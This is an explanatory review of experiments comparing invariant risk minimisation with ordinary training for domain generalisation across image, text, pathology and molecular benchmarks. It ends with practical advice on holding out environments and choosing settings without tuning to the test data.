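DomainBed starts training from networks that have already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024), Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that this gave the networks information about test environments made up of photographs, so they reran the tests from a different starting point. On Office-Home, with the ImageNet network, training only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy and training the whole network gave 65.5%. With a network that had learned from images without class labels, training only the last layer gave 43.4% and training the whole network gave 57.3%. Much of the original score therefore probably came from ImageNet rather than from the training environments.

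They then compared ten methods on five datasets. SWAD looks for solutions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss, and does not penalise differences between environments.

| Starting network | ERM | IRM | CORAL | SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with ImageNet labels | 69.6% | 67.5% | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50, trained without labels | 65.7% | 65.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
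| Vision transformer, trained without labels | 71.8% | 71.6% | 71.9% | 73.8% |

IRM's score moved closer to ERM's but stayed below it. Most of the original gap came from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. In the second row, IRM scores 39.1% and ERM 39.3%. Yu and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet because the loss was still falling at the usual 5,000, so IRM's low original score may be partly due to stopping training too soon.

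One of the five datasets, NICO++, defines its environments by background, such as grass or water. IRM and ERM were within half a point of each other in all three comparisons on NICO++, although such environments seem ideal for IRM. The gap was probably small because all classes in an environment share the same kind of background, so the background doesn't predict the class the way it does in the cow and camel example.

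### Which part of the error invariance penalties reduce

A test score combines several kinds of failure. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), separate them by measuring four error rates, all on the same trained representation:

1. The model's error in the training environments.
2. The error in the new environments of the best classifier fitted to those environments alone.
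3. The error there of one classifier fitted to the training and new environments together.
4. The error there of the model's own classifier.

The first error rate measures underfitting, and the increase from each rate to the next shows what else went wrong. A large increase at step 2 means the representation has lost the information needed to tell the classes apart in the new environments. A large increase at step 3 means the information is there but arranged differently than in the training environments. A large increase at step 4 means some classifier would work in all the environments, but training did not find it.

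In their version of Coloured MNIST, each digit has its own random colour in each environment. The representation kept the classes separable in almost every run, but the last two steps added so much error that the total usually exceeded 80%. Every method failed in this way, including IRM, except a penalty called HSIC, which removes information about the environment from the representation. HSIC reduced the error in the new environment to 9%, the same as in training.

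IRM could hardly have succeeded here, because each random colour occurs in only one environment. What a colour predicts therefore can't be compared across environments, so colour passes the invariance test by default. HSIC still removes colour, because colour reveals the environment.

The pattern was different on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue slides from five hospitals. For models that performed well, the largest part of the error at an unseen hospital came from lost information. As training made the hospitals harder to tell apart, the representation of the unseen hospitals became less reliable, even with ERM. A penalty that makes the hospitals even harder to tell apart is therefore unlikely to help.

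Galstyan and colleagues then took a network trained on ImageNet without labels, froze it and trained only the final classifier.

| Method | Error at the validation hospital | Error at the test hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, whole network trained from scratch | 16.4% | 28.7% |
| ERM, frozen network | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| ERM, frozen network, no weight decay | 9.7% | 7.0% |
| IRM, frozen network | 14.7% | 8.1% |

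Freezing the representation removed most of the error at the test hospital, though the frozen network also had a different architecture and had been trained on far more images. IRM should have reduced the remaining error from the classifier, but it did no better than ERM.

### Shortcuts planted in text

IRM beats ordinary training most clearly in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, which used three text datasets and three methods of producing a shortcut. The first method inserted a word tied to the outcome, such as "moon" or "sun", before every common function word. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the recorded outcome and the inserted word. The third kept or dropped texts so that an existing property, such as length or a review's star rating, became associated with the outcome.

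In the experiments with the first kind of inserted word and those with selection, the shortcut matched the outcome in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in none of the test examples. In the experiment with the hidden variable, the word falsely signaled that variable 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test set. IRM and ERM trained the same linear classifier on a frozen language model, so only the objective differed.

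| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews, ERM / IRM | News topics, ERM / IRM | Film genres, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM did better than ordinary training in all nine comparisons on the reversed test data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data that resembled the training set, it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it gave up a shortcut that works there.

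The next table shows test accuracy as the share of wrong outcomes in the training data rises. The shortcut is the inserted word that depends on the outcome, and IRM's penalty weight is 100.

| Wrong outcomes in training | Book reviews, ERM / IRM | News topics, ERM / IRM | Film genres, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2% / 67.6% | 80.7% / 73.3% | 51.6% / 68.5% |
| 10% | 24.8% / 67.1% | 64.5% / 78.2% | 35.0% / 71.6% |
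| 20% | 11.2% / 67.2% | 41.0% / 80.2% | 14.9% / 73.3% |
| 25% | 6.1% / 67.2% | 30.9% / 80.5% | 7.5% / 73.8% |

The researchers added noise to the outcomes before inserting the words, so the noise weakened the true signal but left the shortcut intact. At 20% noise, a model that read the text perfectly would match the recorded outcome 80% of the time, no better than the inserted word does on average. ERM therefore switched to relying on the shortcut, while IRM's accuracy rose or barely changed. But with clean outcomes, ERM beat IRM on news topics, where the text alone was informative enough.

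These results look better than a user should expect, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose the penalty weight by comparing accuracy on the reversed test data, which a real user would not have. Second, for the hidden variable, ERM beats every version of IRM in the tuning results, on all three datasets and at all noise levels. This contradicts the main results and the paper's description of IRM as consistently better, so the second row of the results table is the least reliable.

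The same paper also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. Each task was to tell two professions apart, such as physician and nurse. The researchers selected biographies so that gender matched the profession's usual gender 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and never at test. They also flipped a quarter of the training outcomes to make gender a more competitive predictor. Over ten pairs, average accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. IRM's gain was larger when the professions were similar (44 points) than when they were very different (27 points). In a single run with six professions, ERM reached 71%, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue.

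### Noise and memorisation

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, give a different explanation of why noise hurts ERM. They consider a model large enough to memorise any example it can't otherwise get right. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, a share $\eta$ of the outcomes are wrong, and the shortcut agrees with the true outcome at rate $\gamma$. A model that relies on the invariant features has to memorise only the wrong outcomes, $n\eta$ examples. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorise every example where the shortcut and the recorded outcome differ:

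$$n\left[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta) + \gamma\eta\right].$$

The shortcut therefore requires memorising

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

more examples. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 50 more examples when the outcomes are clean but only 25 when a quarter are wrong. If the shortcut is also simpler to learn, noise can tip the balance in its favour. More data has the opposite effect, because the number of extra examples grows with $n$.

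In this analysis the noise weakens the shortcut too, so the invariant features remain more accurate throughout. ERM fails because it can easily memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. Memorisation can't be the main cause in the text experiments, because a linear classifier with 768 inputs had to fit tens of thousands of examples. IRM's advantage there must come mostly from comparing the environments.

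Qiao and Low found that ERM was competitive with IRM on Coloured MNIST when the outcomes were clean, but fell well behind as noise increased. After long training with 25% noise, ERM had memorised the wrong outcomes, but IRM had not. Some of IRM's advantage on this dataset may therefore come from a general resistance to overconfident predictions, which other kinds of regularisation could also provide.

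The advantage disappeared on real images. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments each, giving one environment twice as many minority examples as the other. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5% | 64.6% | 71.7% | 65.4% |
| IRM | 78.5% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.4% |
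| REx | 78.3% | 66.6% | 73.9% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.6% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 61.7% |

No method was best in every setting. IRM beat ERM only on clean CelebA, and that lead is within its standard error of 4.3 points. On PACS with 25% noise, IRM reached 71.0% and ERM 74.5%.

Qiao and Low suggest three reasons. First, networks pretrained on ImageNet need fewer training steps and so memorise less. Second, the spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the true one, since gender could be harder to recognise than hair colour. Third, the environments may be too similar, with the shortcut's strength differing by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 10 in Coloured MNIST. The group sizes in the standard Waterbirds training set imply a larger gap of about 3 points. Even with that gap, the IRMv1 penalty on a predictor that uses only the background would be less than a third of the penalty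 on one that uses only colour in Coloured MNIST.

### When the environment affects the outcome itself

All of these tests assume that some stable relationship exists. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, the same X-ray has a different chance of a positive diagnosis at each one, and no representation of the image can satisfy the invariance condition. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, therefore model the variation instead of trying to remove it. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model can take the form

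$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x, e)}{P(Y=0 \mid x, e)} = \beta^\top f(x) + \gamma_e, \qquad \gamma_e \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $f$ is a neural network and $\gamma_e$ is a shift specific to environment $e$. A hospital that diagnoses more readily has a higher $\gamma_e$. In a new environment the shift is unknown, so the model averages over its distribution.

Their comparison with invariance starts from $L(f)$, the information about the outcome that a representation $f$ loses, and splits it into parts:

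$$L(f) = D(f) + W(f) - c.$$

The constant $c$ is how much knowing the environment would improve prediction from the full input, and it is the same for every representation. The first term, $D(f)$, is how much knowing the environment would improve prediction from the representation alone, and an invariant learner tries to bring it to zero. The second term, $W(f)$, is how much the rest of the input could improve on the representation's predictions within an environment. Reducing $D(f)$ can increase $W(f)$, and if $W(f)$ rises by more than $D(f)$ falls, the invariant representation predicts less well on average.

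This argument concerns average performance over new environments drawn from the same population as the training ones. The best predictor by that measure is the ordinary $P(Y \mid X)$, which ERM also estimates. Modelling the shifts can give a better estimate than ERM when there are few environments, but this modelling does not protect against a shortcut that reverses in an environment unlike the others.

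In their experiments, the random-shift model beat ERM and IRM on simulated data, a version of Coloured MNIST, Camelyon17 and four tasks that predict whether a molecule is active in a laboratory test. The molecule results need care:

| Laboratory test | ERM | IRM | Random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0 ± 18.8% | 86.2 ± 7.0% | 90.8 ± 0.7% |
| 686979 | 79.0 ± 3.6% | 72.1 ± 15.1% | 82.8 ± 0.0% |
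| 504332 | 64.9 ± 25.2% | 65.3 ± 18.6% | 86.6 ± 0.0% |
| 686978 | 65.4 ± 20.4% | 72.7 ± 3.0% | 77.1 ± 0.2% |

On two of the tests, the new model's accuracy did not vary between runs, as would happen if it called every molecule inactive. If 86.6% of the molecules in the third row were inactive, predicting a 13.4% chance of activity for every molecule would give a mean squared error of 0.116, close to the 0.120 that Slavutsky and Blei report for their model. The model may therefore have beaten the other methods by avoiding their overconfident errors, without learning much about the molecules.

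Diaz and colleagues raise a related objection in their study of medical image segmentation, where the task is to outline organs or tumours in 3D scans. If the unstable features contain information that the stable ones lack, the best predictor for any one environment uses both. But the best way to use an unstable feature can differ between environments. In the Coloured MNIST test set, colour is highly informative if you know that its link to the label is reversed, but a model can't learn about the reversal from the other two environments, which are the ones it is trained on.

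MaskGen is a method meant to let a single model use both kinds of feature without depending too much on the unstable ones. It gives a network the raw scan together with features from a frozen model that responds similarly to scans from different scanners. During training, it blanks out random parts of this input so that the network can't rely on the scan alone. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true outlines on validation data, where 100 is perfect.

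| Dataset | Stable features only | Both, no masking | Both, half masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | 64.4 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| Brain tumours | 41.3 | 41.7 | 47.2 |
| Brain arteries | 51.7 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| Heart | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Abdominal MRI, different phases | 54.7 | 51.8 | 60.6 |
| Prostate | 83.7 | 84.5 | 87.2 |

Adding the scan without masking helped on three datasets and hurt on three, while adding it with masking helped on five of the six. This is evidence against discarding every unstable feature, but it doesn't test IRM directly, because the experiments did not include IRM and had no environment labels.

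### Are the methods weak, or the environments uninformative?

The ties on image benchmarks may mean that IRM is a weak method, or that the benchmark environments don't expose the features that cause trouble. Comparing results across datasets can't settle which, because the datasets also differ in size, noise and starting network. Changing only the environments gives more useful evidence.

Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM in 2021 on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. According to *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, IRM helped only a little when the environments were the text's natural genres, and did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was. The 2026 paper also ran its own experiment, which varied the gap in the shortcut's strength between environments while keeping the average strength the same. With no gap, IRM had no difference between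 environments to use and behaved like ERM. As the gap widened, IRM's accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed tended to rise. Both results favour the second explanation.

But better environments don't remove every weakness. Coloured MNIST has suitable environments, yet in DomainBed, IRM only tied with ERM unless its settings were chosen using test data. The text study also used test data to choose its penalty weight. A method that works only at the right penalty weight is weak in practice if users have no reliable way to find that weight. Unsuitable environments and the difficulty of choosing a penalty weight don't fully explain the Camelyon17 results, because much of the error came from lost information that an invariance penalty isn't designed to restore.

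Invariant learning's advantage over ERM also depends on how unreliable the shortcut is in the test environment. In Coloured MNIST, a rule that follows colour beats one that follows shape in any new environment where colour agrees with the outcome more than 75% of the time. Most of IRM's large wins come from tests in which the shortcut is always or nearly always wrong. If a shortcut will weaken only slightly after deployment, ERM can still be the better choice.

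These experiments suggest IRM is worth trying when a shortcut predicts the outcome about as well as the true features do, the shortcut's strength clearly differs between training environments, and the shortcut could fail badly in use. If the environments differ mainly in appearance, a better pretrained network will probably help more than IRM.

### Choosing environments to hold out

You can judge your own model by holding out whole environments that differ from the training ones in the way you expect deployment to differ. For a model that will be used in new hospitals, this means holding out whole hospitals. Testing on randomly chosen patients from the training hospitals favours a model that relies on shortcuts specific to those hospitals, because the shortcuts still work on those patients.

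The final test should use different environments from those used to choose settings. With five hospitals, you could reserve one for testing and leave out each of the other four in turn to choose the settings, which leaves three for training each time. This procedure fails with only two training environments, because leaving one out gives IRM a single environment and nothing to compare it with. That probably contributed to the low Coloured MNIST scores in the second row of the DomainBed table.

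One validation environment may not be enough. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found practically no correlation between accuracy at the validation hospital and accuracy at the test hospital. The test hospital had a higher error than the validation hospital when they trained a network from scratch, but a lower error when they used the frozen one.

Testing in several environments also makes it harder to tune a model to one of them by accident. Yu and colleagues compared settings chosen on data resembling the training data with settings chosen on the test data. On one group of NICO++ environments, choosing settings on the test data raised accuracy by 0.49 points when there was one test environment and by 0.10 points when the same settings had to be used for three.

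If the shortcut you suspect works in all your environments, you can build a test set where it fails by keeping only the examples where the feature points to the wrong outcome. The text study did this with review ratings and text length. You need to know the feature's value only for the test examples.

Report accuracy separately for examples where the shortcut helps and where it misleads, because an average can hide the difference. In another experiment in the text study, the names of two actors served as shortcuts for whether a film review was positive or negative:

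| Reviews | ERM | IRM, penalty weight 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All test reviews | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| No name added | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with the outcome | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name disagrees with the outcome | 57.4% | 67.1% |

ERM looks better overall but loses almost 19 points when a misleading name is added. IRM also responded to the names, since a misleading name lowered its accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive ones by 5.1. Its overall figures don't show this, so it is worth checking accuracy for each outcome separately as well.

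Compare the result with an ERM model that has the same starting network, the same number of tuning attempts and the same validation data.

A good score in a held-out environment doesn't show that the model ignores a shortcut, because the shortcut may work there too. It is also weak evidence about performance in other environments. If a model is tested at four hospitals drawn at random from all those of interest and passes at every one, the 95% upper limit on the share of all hospitals where it would fail is still 53%. With ten hospitals the limit is 26%, and with twenty it is 14%. Testing more patients at the same four hospitals would give a more precise estimate of accuracy at each one, but would not lower the 53% limit.
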